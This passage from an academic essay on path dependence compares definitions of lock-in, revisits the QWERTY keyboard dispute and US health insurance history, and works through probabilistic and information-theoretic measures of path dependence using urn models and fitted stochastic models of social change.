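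A third definition treats lock-in as a stable equilibrium that only a large push can upset. In the market where nine customers in ten follow the majority of three earlier buyers, suppose product A has settled at a 15 per cent share. If 1,000 people have bought so far, A needs 700 extra buyers in a row to reach one half, which gives it only an even chance of winning. If 10,000 people have bought, it needs 7,000. The two equilibria are the same in both cases, but the push needed to move between them grows with the market. Stability is a yes-or-no property, so it does not capture this difference.

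Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) define organisational lock-in as the last of three phases in which the range of options narrows. In the preformation phase, managers have many options, though the organisation's existing rules and culture already favour some of them. At the critical juncture, a decision, large or small, sets off a self-reinforcing process. In the formation phase, one pattern spreads through three of the effects that Pierson takes from Arthur (learning through practice, the benefit of doing what others do, and the wish to back the winner) and through the fit between related practices. Other outcomes are still possible, but reversal becomes increasingly hard. In the lock-in phase, the organisation keeps reproducing the pattern even when better alternatives appear, and newcomers have to adopt it.

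Schreyögg and Sydow describe this last phase as a corridor, because people in organisations keep some room for variation. They reserve fully deterministic lock-in for technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard. One way to measure the corridor's width is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. If a firm is equally likely to choose any of eight ways of organising its work, the result is 8. If one way has a probability of 60 per cent and the others share the rest equally, the result is about 2.6, and at 95 per cent it is about 1.1.

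Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, use "lock-in" to mean being stuck with something bad even though a better alternative exists, people know about it, and the costs of switching are not high. Levi, by contrast, requires high costs of reversal. A single case can meet both definitions only if the costs differ between individuals and the group, as in the example of the two conventions.

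| Definition | A process is locked in when | Degrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing state | The probability of leaving is zero | No |
| Cost of reversal (Levi) | Going back is very expensive | Yes, by cost |
| Stable equilibrium | Small deviations die out | Yes, by the size of the push needed |
| Narrowing of options (Sydow and colleagues) | One pattern dominates and newcomers must adopt it | Yes, by the width of the corridor |
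| Avoidable loss (Liebowitz and Margolis) | A known, better and affordable alternative goes unused | No, though the loss can be large or small |

Measures based on costs, pushes and corridors are hard to compare, but the probability of remaining on the path for a given time provides a common scale. If the chance of leaving is p each year, the chance of remaining after T years is (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 1/50, it is 13 per cent after a century. With p = 1/1,000, it is 90 per cent after a century and 37 per cent after a millennium. In an absorbing state it is 100 per cent for any T. Costs alone do not determine this probability. In the earlier example, the groups of ten and of fifty people have identical payoffs, so an individual who switches alone bears the same cost in both, but the smaller group leaves its convention after about three years on average and the larger one after about two billion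 years.

Lock-in is a condition at a given moment and depends on the probability that the process will leave its present state, whereas path dependence is a property of the whole process and depends on whether the probability of an outcome differs between histories. The market of identical adopters, in which A wins every rerun, ends in lock-in without path dependence. The group of ten is path dependent over one year but escapes within ten years. Some definitions of path dependence, including that of Vergne and Durand, exclude this second case because they make lock-in the final stage of the process.

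### Inefficiency and the three degrees

Much of the interest in path dependence comes from stories of bad outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by how much harm they involve. A table in Arthur's 1989 article, similar to the earlier example of identical adopters, shows the distinction most clearly. Technology A is worth 10 points to the first adopter and 0.1 more for each earlier adopter. Technology B is worth 4 points to the first adopter and 0.3 more for each earlier adopter, so everybody chooses A.

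- *First-degree* path dependence is persistence without inefficiency. If only 40 people ever adopt, A gives them 478 points in total and B would have given them 394. The first choice binds everyone and harms nobody.
- *Second-degree* path dependence involves an error that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose 100 people arrive when everyone had good reason to expect 40. A gives them 1,495 points, and B would have given them 1,885. People regret the outcome, but the decision was right given what they knew.
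- *Third-degree* path dependence involves an error that people could have avoided. Suppose everybody knew that 100 people were coming. B's owner could have paid the first adopter 6 points to choose B, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, after which B needs no more help. This would have cost 63 points and created a gain of 390.

Liebowitz and Margolis regard only third-degree path dependence as a market failure. They adopt the economist Oliver Williamson's standard of *remediability*, under which a critic of the market has to name a policy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including administration. They think third-degree cases are rare or non-existent in markets, because entrepreneurs look for opportunities like a gain of 390 points for an outlay of 63. If nobody owns B, a firm may be able to develop a version it can own, or a large buyer may profit from adopting B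 on its own.

Liebowitz and Margolis add that consumers who expect 100 adopters will choose B from the start. This holds if everyone's payoff keeps growing as others join, because the first adopter can then expect 34 points from B and will be glad to wait. But if adopters receive only what the technology offers on the day they choose, as in Arthur's model with two types of adopter, the first adopter gets 4 points from B whatever happens later, so foresight gives no reason to choose it. The argument from ownership holds on both readings of the table.

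The law professor Mark Roe classifies path dependence differently. He calls it weak if the chosen path is as good as some alternatives, semi-strong if the path is inferior but not worth fixing, and strong if it is highly inefficient but people cannot correct it. Liebowitz and Margolis would not class Roe's strong case as third-degree if no feasible correction ever existed.

The three degrees also cover cases that are not path dependent in Page's sense. In Arthur's table, A wins every rerun, so there is only one equilibrium, yet the example can illustrate all three degrees. *An Overview of Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz 1997), a draft of the entry, defined the degrees by sensitivity to initial conditions. The published version replaces this with the "persistence of prior conditions or decisions", so a port on the only harbour has first-degree path dependence under the published definition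 but none under the draft's.

David replied to such criticism that path dependence need not imply market failure. His 1994 definition already supports this because it does not involve efficiency. It defines a path-dependent process as one that cannot shake off the effects of past events and is drawn towards one of several possible "attractors". For example, if all that matters is that drivers keep to the same side of the road, left and right are equally good, and the choice between them can be entirely path dependent without leaving anyone worse off. But David also believed that history had produced bad outcomes, and the keyboard was his main example.

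### The QWERTY dispute

David begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal type bars often collided when the typist struck them in quick succession. The bars struck the underside of the paper, so the typist did not notice a jam until later. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the collisions. The arms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873, and its mechanics completed the layout. The finished layout happened to put all the letters of "type writer" in one row, which salesmen could show off.

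QWERTY's early lead was tiny. David estimates that the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs avoided typebar collisions, and some had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose ten home-row letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the one most typists knew. As one layout spread, training and hiring for it became cheaper. It was also becoming easy for manufacturers to change their keys but expensive for typists to retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into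 standardization on the wrong system".

David calls QWERTY the "wrong" system by comparison with the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He also mentions Apple's advertising claim that the Dvorak layout made typing 20 to 40 per cent faster.

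Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*. They traced most claims for the Dvorak keyboard to Dvorak's own writings and found that Dvorak himself, a lieutenant commander, had supervised the Navy study, which they call "transparently rigged". Other trials showed little or no advantage for the Dvorak layout. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their broader complaint that David's "sterile model of competition" leaves out entrepreneurs, guarantees, rentals, mergers and advertising.

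The Navy result can no longer support David's verdict, but Dvorak may still have a small advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, notes that typists were 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster with Dvorak in three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite. He argues that a product with such an advantage would normally beat its rivals unless something prevented it. How much the advantage matters depends on the typist. A gain of 5 per cent saves about an hour in every 21 hours of typing. If retraining took 100 hours, an experienced typist would need about a year of full-time typing to recover the time, and many would sensibly not retrain. A beginner has to learn some layout anyway, and would get the gain with almost no extra effort if Dvorak machines and jobs were as common as QWERTY ones.

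Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, then examined the origins of the QWERTY layout. The chance that random placement would put the seven letters of "typewriter" in the top row is about 1 in 5,000, so he concluded that somebody had put them there on purpose. On Sholes's machine the type bars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. More importantly, Kay found that the letters next to each other on the circle rarely occur together in English.

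Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, tested this on the Remington No. 7 of 1896. He counted how often neighbouring letters on the circle occur next to each other in the text of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*:

| Layout on the Remington No. 7 | Risky letter pairs in the novel | One for every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
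| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

The French, German and Italian keyboards differ from QWERTY by a few swapped letters, and Kay argues that these swaps adapt the layout to the letter pairs of each language. In *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins* (*Research Policy*, 2013), he concludes that QWERTY succeeded through technical merit rather than historical accident.

Two years earlier, Kay had read the same kind of evidence as strong support for David and Arthur, because QWERTY solved a temporary problem. Later typewriters printed where the typist could see, and David had already observed that the technical reason for QWERTY was disappearing just as the industry adopted it. The fact that QWERTY was a good solution to a problem in 1873 does not explain why people still used it after the problem had gone.

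Kay's count also leaves much of the layout undetermined. On the Remington No. 7, each of the nine top-row letters from W to P has a type bar separated from those of all other letters by numbers or punctuation marks. Those nine letters could therefore appear in any of 362,880 orders without changing the figure of 158. Avoiding jams explains why a rerun of history would probably not have produced an alphabetical keyboard, but not why W, E, R, T and Y follow the Q in that order. Whether QWERTY "always wins" depends on whether we mean this exact layout or any layout that rarely jams.

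Galbraith and Kay searched about 600 letters and papers of Sholes's partner James Densmore and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They infer that the partners were guarding a trade secret, but the partners may instead have thought the layout unimportant compared with their other mechanical problems. Galbraith and Kay also suggest that QWERTY survives on modern computers for reasons separate from path dependence, which would put it in the same cell of the table as the port.

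In a published comment on Kay's article, Arthur called the keyboard the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Kay illustrates the two sides with a remark by the economist Paul Krugman that "in the world of QWERTY one cannot trust markets to get it right", and with the work of Liebowitz and Margolis. This helps to explain why so much of the dispute concerns whether Dvorak is faster, a matter that many definitions of path dependence do not depend on. The verdict on QWERTY varies with the definition:

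| Definition | What it requires of QWERTY | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among several outcomes (David) | Another layout could have become the standard | Likely for the exact layout, less so for one that often jams |
| Contingent beginning (Mahoney) | Earlier conditions do not explain the layout | Doubtful, since Sholes was solving a known problem |
| Self-reinforcement ending in lock-in (Sydow and colleagues) | Typists, schools and offices reinforced one another's choices | Plausible, and Kay assumed it in 2011 |
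| High cost of reversal (Levi) | Going back is expensive | True for trained typists, much less so for beginners |
| Third-degree path dependence (Liebowitz and Margolis) | People passed up a better layout that was worth the cost of switching | Not shown |

Evidence from other markets bears mainly on the last row. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year head start over VHS and still lost, because home users wanted longer recordings. Broadcasters, who rarely exchanged tapes with households, chose the Beta format for its advantages in editing. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein 2009) quotes a laboratory study of competing platforms in which the players never got stuck on the inferior one in sixty rounds, even when it had a substantial head start. Both cases suggest that an early lead does not protect a clearly worse product. Neither shows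 what happens between two products of nearly equal quality, where an early lead could decide the outcome with little harm to anybody.

### Employer-provided health insurance in the United States

Liebowitz and Margolis limit their optimism to markets. Like Pierson, they accept that bad social and political arrangements may be quite permanent, partly because the people who would gain from a change often cannot compensate those who would lose.

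The political scientist Jacob Hacker describes such a case in American health policy. Pierson cites his 1998 comparison of health care systems as an example of work on path dependence, and Hacker developed the American part in his book *The Divided Welfare State* (2002). He argues that the order of events was crucial, specifically whether a government set up public insurance before or after private insurance had enrolled much of the population.

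In the United States, private health insurance came first. Congress left health insurance out of the Social Security Act of 1935. During the Second World War, wage controls did not cover insurance benefits, so employers offered these benefits to compete for workers. Private insurance covered less than a tenth of Americans in 1940 and about half by 1950, and in 1954 Congress confirmed that workers would not pay income tax on their employers' contributions. President Truman's proposal for national insurance failed in the late 1940s. Medicare and Medicaid, which Congress created in 1965, covered mainly the elderly and some of the poor, whom employers' plans largely left out. This reduced the pressure for a programme that would cover everyone else.

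The sequence is self-reinforcing in Mahoney's sense, because each extension of private cover gave more insurers, employers, unions and insured workers a reason to defend it. It also fits Levi's definition of lock-in, since it became harder to reverse. A universal public plan would have replaced the existing cover of fewer than one in ten Americans in 1940, and that of half of Americans in 1950. The system is not in an absorbing state, however, because Congress could still change it by an ordinary law.

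Whether the outcome was path dependent is harder to settle. A critic could argue that the American system of government, which offers many opportunities to block a bill, would have stopped national insurance regardless of the order of events. Employer-provided insurance would then be persistent for the same reason as the port. Hacker's comparison with Britain and Canada is the main evidence against this. Canada is the more useful case because its medical profession and private insurance resembled those of the United States, yet it adopted public insurance after Saskatchewan introduced a hospital plan in 1947. However, Canada has a parliamentary system, in which a majority government can usually pass its bills, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the order of events from that of the political system.

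## Measuring path dependence in a whole system

Hacker's comparison with Canada leaves room for doubt partly because each country has had only one history. If we knew every state a system can be in, and the probability of moving from each state to every other, we could calculate how much an early event changed the outcome. Bramson's 2008 paper proposes measures of this kind, which leave the mechanism aside. He likens the approach to statistics, which can describe data without explaining them. Earlier researchers built a separate model and measure for each case, so nobody could compare the results. Bramson wants figures that mean the same thing for a legal system as for a market.

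### The cascade urn as a set of states

In Bramson's framework, a state is a complete description of the system's features at one moment. The number of states is finite, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.

Page's cascade urn, in which fair draws continue until the same colour comes up three times in a row, needs seven states. They are the start, a run of one maroon, a run of two maroons, a permanent lock on maroon, and the same three for brown. Let a be the chance that the urn ends up maroon after a run of one maroon, and b the chance after a run of two. After two maroons in a row, the next draw either locks the urn on maroon or starts a run of one brown. By symmetry, maroon wins from a run of one brown with probability 1 − a, so

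b = ½ + ½(1 − a)

After one maroon, the next draw either extends the run to two or starts a brown run, so

a = ½b + ½(1 − a)

The solution is a = 4/7 and b = 5/7. The chance of ending up maroon is therefore 1/2 before the first draw, 4/7 after one maroon, 5/7 after two in a row and 1 after three. If a brown draw follows two maroons, the chance falls to 3/7, the same as if the first draw had been brown.

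### Bramson's three definitions

Bramson uses "path sensitivity" as a general name for the ways a system's past can affect its behaviour, and defines three forms of it. He describes this part of the paper as "work in progress".

*Path preclusion* occurs when a transition makes some states unreachable. The *reach* of a state, R(S), is the set of states that the system may enter from it by some sequence of transitions. Any reduction in the size of the reach across a transition is weak path preclusion, and its degree for the transition from Sᵢ to Sⱼ is

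1 − |R(Sⱼ)| / |R(Sᵢ)|

Strong path preclusion is a reduction in the number of reference states that the system can still reach. The analyst chooses the reference states, for example all the absorbing states. If E(S) is the number of them within reach of S, the degree of strong preclusion is the "tippiness", which Bramson defines for a state as

1 − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ E(Sⱼ)/E(Sᵢ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from Sᵢ to Sⱼ. He also speaks of the tippiness of a single transition but gives no separate formula for it. The natural reading is 1 − E(Sⱼ)/E(Sᵢ).

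*Trajectory forcing* occurs when a transition leads the system through a specified sequence of states. The force of an exact path is the product of the probabilities of the transitions along it. In the cascade urn, the path from one maroon straight to the lock has a force of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance of ending up maroon is higher, at 4/7, because the urn can also reach that outcome after passing through brown.

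*Path dependence*, in Bramson's narrow sense, concerns the next step. A state's exit transitions are path dependent if and only if their probabilities change conditional on previous states. The degree to which the exits from Sᵢ depend on a set of histories H is

Σⱼ (P(Sᵢ→Sⱼ) − P(Sᵢ→Sⱼ | H))²

The table applies the preclusion measures to the cascade urn, with the two locked states as reference states.

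| Transition | Weak preclusion | Strong preclusion | Chance of ending up maroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to one maroon | 0 | 0 | From 1/2 to 4/7 |
| One maroon to two | 0 | 0 | From 4/7 to 5/7 |
| Two maroons to three | 5/6 | 1/2 | From 5/7 to 1 |

Both preclusion measures stay at zero until the urn locks, since all six later states remain reachable, and then they jump. Because they depend only on which states are reachable, not on how likely each one is, they miss the gradual narrowing that most authors have in mind when they speak of a path. They are also fragile. If a locked urn had one chance in a million of reopening at each draw, every later state would again be reachable, and weak preclusion at the last step would fall from 5/6 to zero, although the urn would behave almost exactly as before.

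The measure of path dependence itself has a different weakness. With the seven states above, the urn is a Markov process, so the degree is zero everywhere. Bramson recognises that a memoryless model seems an odd tool for finding memory. He answers that the model gives the odds for someone who knows only the current state, and the original sequences may then show that knowing earlier states allows better predictions.

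Suppose an analyst records only the colour of the last draw. If the third draw is maroon, the fourth is maroon with probability 5/8, because in one case out of four the first two draws were also maroon and the urn is already locked. After three maroons the probability is 1, so the degree of path dependence is (5/8 − 1)² + (3/8 − 0)² = 0.28. For the other histories ending in maroon it is 0.03. The urn has two equilibria under either description, yet Bramson's formula gives zero for the full description and a positive number for the one that records only the last draw. The formula measures how much memory the chosen states leave out, which is separate from equilibrium dependence.

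Bramson's numerical example also needs a correction. A state has two predecessors and two exits, x and y. The system always leaves by y after one predecessor, and leaves by x with probability 0.8 after the other. Bramson assumes that the system arrives equally often from both and that x has an overall probability of 0.5, which gives degrees of 0.5 and 0.18. But with equal arrivals, the overall probability of x is the average of 0 and 0.8, which is 0.4, so both degrees are 0.32.

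### How much the early draws settle

To measure equilibrium dependence, we need the change in the odds of the final outcome, which information theory lets us express in bits. If an outcome has two possible results, one with probability p, its *entropy* is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when the results are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the cascade urn, one maroon draw reduces the entropy of the final colour from 1 bit to 0.985, so it provides about 0.01 bits of information. Two maroons in a row provide about 0.14 bits, and three provide the full bit.

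The decisive draws in this urn come early, but the first draw is rarely one of them. Averaged over all possible sequences, the first draw provides 0.01 bits of information, the first three 0.29 and the first ten 0.84. Most of this information comes from runs that have locked in by then, which make up a quarter of all runs after three draws and 83 per cent after ten.

In *Tipping Points*, Lamberson and Page (2012) similarly propose using changes in the probabilities of a system's future states to identify when it tips. They measure these changes by entropy reduction and entropy divergence, which agree when all outcomes start out equally likely but can otherwise differ sharply. Suppose a law has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and a scandal reduces this to 50 per cent. The future is now harder to predict, so entropy rises by 0.53 bits and entropy reduction is negative. The standard measure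 of divergence between the old odds and the new is 0.74 bits, which better reflects how much the scandal mattered.

Bits are less convenient when the outcome is a quantity. The final share in the Pólya urn can take any value from 0 to 1, and no finite number of bits would fix it exactly. Here we can use the share of the variance in the final outcome that the draws so far have settled. It takes four steps to derive:

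1. The next draw leaves the expected share unchanged, so the best forecast of the final share is the current one. After n draws, k of them maroon, this is (k + 1)/(n + 2).
2. Every k from 0 to n is equally likely, and a variable that takes n + 1 consecutive whole numbers with equal probability has variance ((n + 1)² − 1)/12, which equals n(n + 2)/12.
3. Dividing by (n + 2)² gives the variance of the forecast, n/(12(n + 2)).
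4. The final share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its variance is 1/12. The settled portion is therefore n/(n + 2).

In a Pólya urn, the first draw accounts for a third of the variance in the long-run share of maroons, the first two draws for half and the first ten for five sixths. The first draw accounts for 34 per cent of the variance in the number of maroons among the first 100 draws, whereas each toss of a fair coin accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the number of heads in 100 tosses.

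We can apply the same measure to the cascade urn by counting a maroon outcome as 1 and a brown one as 0.

| Draws so far | Settled in the cascade urn | Settled in the Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 31% | 60% |
| 5 | 54% | 71% |
| 10 | 84% | 83% |
| 20 | 98% | 91% |

The Pólya urn is far more sensitive to its first few draws, but by the tenth draw the cascade urn is more sensitive because many of its runs have locked completely. A claim that a system is "sensitive to early events" can refer to either pattern.

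The information and variance measures come from standard probability theory, and the urns only illustrate them. Both measures give the portion of the uncertainty that early events settle, so an analyst must also report how much uncertainty there was. In Arthur's model with nine R-adopters in every ten arrivals, A wins 99.9 per cent of the time. The early arrivals settle the outcome, but the total uncertainty was only 0.01 bits. The long-run share of heads in coin tosses has no variance, so there is no uncertainty for early tosses to settle.

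The measures also describe predictability, not causation. In the Pólya urn, the colour of the hundredth draw predicts the final share exactly as well as the colour of the first, and either one alone explains a third of the variance. Yet the first draw affects the later ones, while the hundredth mainly reveals what the urn already contains. The measure also gives n/(n + 2) for a coin whose bias was picked at random before the first toss, even though no toss influences any other.

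*Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information* (2010) uses a relative of the information measure that tracks how much information the past gives about the future across an interval of time. It takes the amount that remains over an infinitely long interval as a sign of emergence. But information can persist without path dependence. If two parties alternate at the top of the ballot, today's ballot reveals which party will be at the top a thousand elections from now, so one bit persists forever, although the equilibrium is the same whichever party went first. The paper treats a similar case, the phase of a clock, as anomalous. *The Elusive Present* (2015) concludes that the measure detects dynamics that never mix, including simple repetition, and cannot serve as a general sign of organisation. A test for path dependence should therefore measure what early events reveal about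 the long-run distribution, not about the state on some distant date.

### Building the model from data

The urn calculations start from known probabilities, but for a real system researchers have to estimate them. Bramson lists three requirements for the data. They must cover a period of time, the system must return to the same states more than once, and the time between observations must be known or fixed. Observing repeated states usually requires several independent trials, and he suggests treating the voters of each American state or county as one trial, although these trials are not fully independent.

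Bramson had sketched a method for turning such data into states and transitions. He planned to write software to automate this, to specify the requirements a data set must meet, and to show that the resulting structure is the one the sample best supports. One intended application was to use a data set on the eighteenth-century British slave trade to identify lasting effects on the stability of African economies and governments. But he concedes in a footnote that social science data are the least likely to meet his requirements. When the data fall short, researchers will usually have to build a model of the system first and derive the transitions from it, which brings back much of the theory the method was meant to avoid.

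*Measuring Dynamical Uncertainty With Revealed Dynamics Markov Models* (2019), by Bramson and two colleagues, carries out the basic step of building a Markov model from data. The method divides the range of each variable into bins and treats every bin that contains data as a state. It then counts the moves from each state to the others and converts the counts into proportions. The paper uses the result to measure how unpredictable a series is, not to measure path dependence.

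The choice of states can make path dependence appear or disappear. Bramson gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which 50 agents of two types live on a grid of 64 squares. A state might record the position of every agent, whether each agent is satisfied, or what each square contains, and this choice determines what the measures can detect. Suppose an analyst watches the first ten draws of many runs of the cascade urn but defines the state as only the last colour drawn. The colour changes on about 28 per cent of draws, so the estimated model switches fairly often between two states. In this model the influence of the first draw shrinks by more than half with every further draw and is negligible after ten. Yet 83 per cent of the urns have locked permanently by then.

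One remedy is to test whether the chosen states have left out any memory. A Markov chain of order k uses the last k states to predict the next one. A chain with a longer memory always fits the data at least as well as one with a shorter memory, as *Learning the Markov order of paths in a network* (2020) explains, so fit alone would always favour the longest. Researchers therefore penalise each extra parameter. The Akaike criterion, for example, is 2p − 2 ln L, where p is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, and lower values are better. *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) instead tests whether the state m steps back still provides information about the current state once the states in between are known, and raises m until it does not.

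*Quantifying the `end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) applied such a check to its data on political regimes, comparing Markov chains of order 0 to 7. Two criteria both favoured order 1, meaning that once a country's present regime was known, adding its earlier regimes did not improve the prediction enough to justify the extra parameters. This supports using the order-1 chain to forecast the next step, but does not show that history is irrelevant in the long run.

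Order tests can miss path dependence. *Order estimation of Markov chains* (2007) proves that its estimator eventually finds the right order if the series is stationary and ergodic, but a path-dependent process violates this assumption. Because a single Pólya urn looks like a biased coin, an order test on one long run will detect no memory. If the analyst pools a thousand urns, the last colour drawn helps predict the next, but the last toss would help just as much in a pool of a thousand coins with different biases.

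### Sparse transitions

Every additional variable multiplies the number of possible states. Six players with four possible actions each can be in 4⁶ = 4,096 states (Bramson prints 1,296, which is 6⁴). Memory also multiplies the number of states. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) points out that a chain of order k is equivalent to a first-order chain whose states are sequences of length k. With ten states and a memory of three steps, there are 1,000 sequences and 9,000 probabilities to estimate.

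Observing every possible transition among n states takes at least n² + 1 observations. The 2019 paper combined the daily exchange rates of three currencies over 4,351 days. With ten bins per currency, the data occupied 132 of the 1,000 possible states, so observing every transition among them would have taken at least 17,425 observations. With 100 bins per currency, the data occupied 2,709 states, with an average of fewer than two observations per state.

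Sparse data are a particular problem for claims of lock-in, because calling a state absorbing means claiming that exits from it never occur. Suppose researchers observe an institution for a total of 300 years across several countries, and no country abandons it. An exit probability of 1 per cent a year would produce such a record about one time in twenty. At that rate the institution would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving another century, whereas an absorbing state would last for ever. The 2019 procedure makes this problem worse, because it assigns a probability of 1 to staying in any state with no observed exit. If a series ends in a state it has not visited before, the model has an absorbing state simply because the data stop there.

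Preclusion measures share this weakness, since a single observed exit can change their value from high to zero. Probabilities of the final outcome are less sensitive, at least over a limited horizon. Raising the estimated exit rate from 0 to 1 per cent a year lowers the chance that the institution will last another decade from 100 to about 90 per cent.

### Fitting one equation to many histories

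A continuous description avoids the need for bins, and lets neighbouring observations inform one another. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, treat countries and historical regions as points that move through a space of a few variables. They describe the movement with a stochastic differential equation,

dx = F(x)dt + √(2D(x)) dW

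where x is the position and dW is random noise. The drift F(x) gives the average direction and speed of change at each position, and the diffusion D(x) gives the size of the random fluctuations there. If the drift is 0.1 a year and the diffusion is 0.02, the expected change over a year is 0.1 and its standard deviation is √0.04 = 0.2. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate both quantities from the observed changes, and they pooled all the units in a data set, so every country follows the same equation.

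The first data set covers 148 countries each year from 1992 to 2022. Its three state variables are the logarithm of GDP per person and summary measures of democracy and inequality, each combining many indicators. The second comes from Seshat, a databank of past societies, and covers 25 regions at intervals of about a century from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE. The researchers condensed 47 of its variables into two. *Scale* combines the population and territory of a region's polity with the size of its largest settlement, and *computation* summarises the polity's capacity to process information through writing, government, infrastructure and money. The third data set gives the frequency of 364 English words in books since 1850.

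The historical regions generally drift from small, simple societies towards large, complex ones, with more randomness at small scales than at large ones. Earlier Seshat research found that regions diverge at intermediate levels of complexity and later converge. On this evidence, the regions took different routes in a common direction, which resembles Page's account of westward expansion in the United States more than a choice between several destinations.

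The pattern for modern countries is closer to path dependence. Countries at low and middle incomes tend to drift towards a single region of moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. At high incomes there are two regions that nearby countries tend to move towards, one with low democracy and one with high democracy. Between them the drift is weak and the random fluctuations are large, so a country there could move towards either. Bae and colleagues simulated 1,000 American histories from the country's position in 1992, and the results for 2022 covered a wide range of democracy and inequality.

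### Exogeneity scores and irreversibility

Bae and colleagues then use the fitted equation to assess individual histories. The local exogeneity score of a change is −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability, under the equation, of a change at least as far from the predicted one. In the example with an expected change of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a change of 0.7 is three standard deviations above expected, so p is 0.0027 and the score is 2.6. A perfectly fitting model would give an average score of 0.43.

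The researchers call high-scoring changes "exogenous perturbations" but stress that the term means only that they are improbable under the fitted model. Such a change may come from a war, a shift in the rules or bad data. This usage fits the earlier argument that an event is exogenous only in relation to a model.

Two more scores describe what happens after a change. The bridge score measures how surprising the second of three observations is, given the first and third. The endpoint score measures how surprising the third is, given only the first. Bae and colleagues label a change "recovered" if only the bridge score is high, "persistent" if only the endpoint score is high, "off-path" if both are, and "localized" if neither is.

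The labels are easy to misread. Suppose a variable without drift, whose changes have a standard deviation of 1, jumps from 0 to 3. If it returns to 0 at the next observation, the bridge score is 4.7 and the endpoint score is 0, so the change has recovered. If it stays at 3, both scores are 1.5, which is moderate. The variable has to jump again, to 6, for the endpoint score to be 4.7 and the bridge score 0. In this simple case, the label for a lasting shift after one accident, which is what students of path dependence look for, is "localized", and "persistent" describes continued movement in the same direction.

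Scores for modern countries rose around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2009 they were higher in the most democratic quarter of countries than in the least democratic, and in 2020 they were higher in the most unequal quarter than in the least unequal. South Korea's peak in 1998 coincides with the Asian financial crisis and the country's first transfer of the presidency to the opposition. In Latium, the region around Rome, one peak around 100 BCE involved rapid growth in scale, and another about a century later involved mainly a jump in computation. A peak around 600 CE, during the Lombard expansion in Italy, fits the recovered pattern. These matches are encouraging, but the researchers linked the peaks to events only after finding the peaks. They consider a high score a reason to study an event further, but not enough to identify it as a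 critical juncture.

*Irreversibility* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a history and the probability of the same history run backwards, both under the fitted equation. A positive value means that the actual order of events was more likely than the reverse. With a constant drift of 0.1 and diffusion of 0.02, each change Δx contributes 0.1 × Δx/0.02, or 5Δx. An increase of 0.1 contributes 0.5, meaning that it is about 1.65 (e⁰·⁵) times as likely as a decrease of the same size.

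Average irreversibility across the 148 countries built up over the three decades, dipping during the financial crisis and temporarily reversing in 2020. All eight world regions had positive averages. When the researchers simulated each country from its own starting position, the simulated rates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the real ones, although the equation contains no information about where a country is. Twelve historical regions had enough data for comparison, and their average rates were mostly positive. Latium's average was near zero because large positive and negative contributions almost cancelled out.

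Neither irreversibility nor an exogeneity score measures path dependence. Suppose a walker on a ring of six points moves clockwise two-thirds of the time and anticlockwise otherwise. Each clockwise step adds ln 2 to the irreversibility, so the total keeps growing, yet in the long run the walker spends a sixth of its time at each point wherever it began. If a coin toss instead places the walker on one of two separate rings, where it moves in either direction with equal probability, its movements have no irreversibility, but the toss permanently determines which ring it is on. An exogeneity score shows how improbable a step was, not whether it changed the long-run outcome. Even a very improbable move in one of Page's balancing processes has no long-run effect. The first draw from a Pólya urn is an ordinary event, but it accounts for a third of the variance in the urn's long-run composition.

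### Assumptions that decide the answer

The form of the equation fitted to modern countries rules out equilibrium dependence, whatever the data. Its rules do not change, and random fluctuations can push a country in any direction from any position. By the same reasoning as in the Ergodic Theorem, such an equation can have at most one long-run distribution. A rich country in the low-democracy region would therefore eventually cross to the other region, so the two regions can only show how long differences between countries last.

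The duration is still worth measuring, and Bae and colleagues' simulations could be used to do so. One could calculate what share of the variance in a country's simulated 2022 outcomes is explained by its simulated position in 2002. For a variable that drifts at random with no feedback, the share would be a third, because ten of the thirty years have passed. A substantially higher share would show that early events carry extra weight, and a lower one would show that their effects tend to fade. The spread of simulated American outcomes in 2022 does not by itself indicate path dependence, since the number of heads in repeated runs of coin tosses also spreads out.

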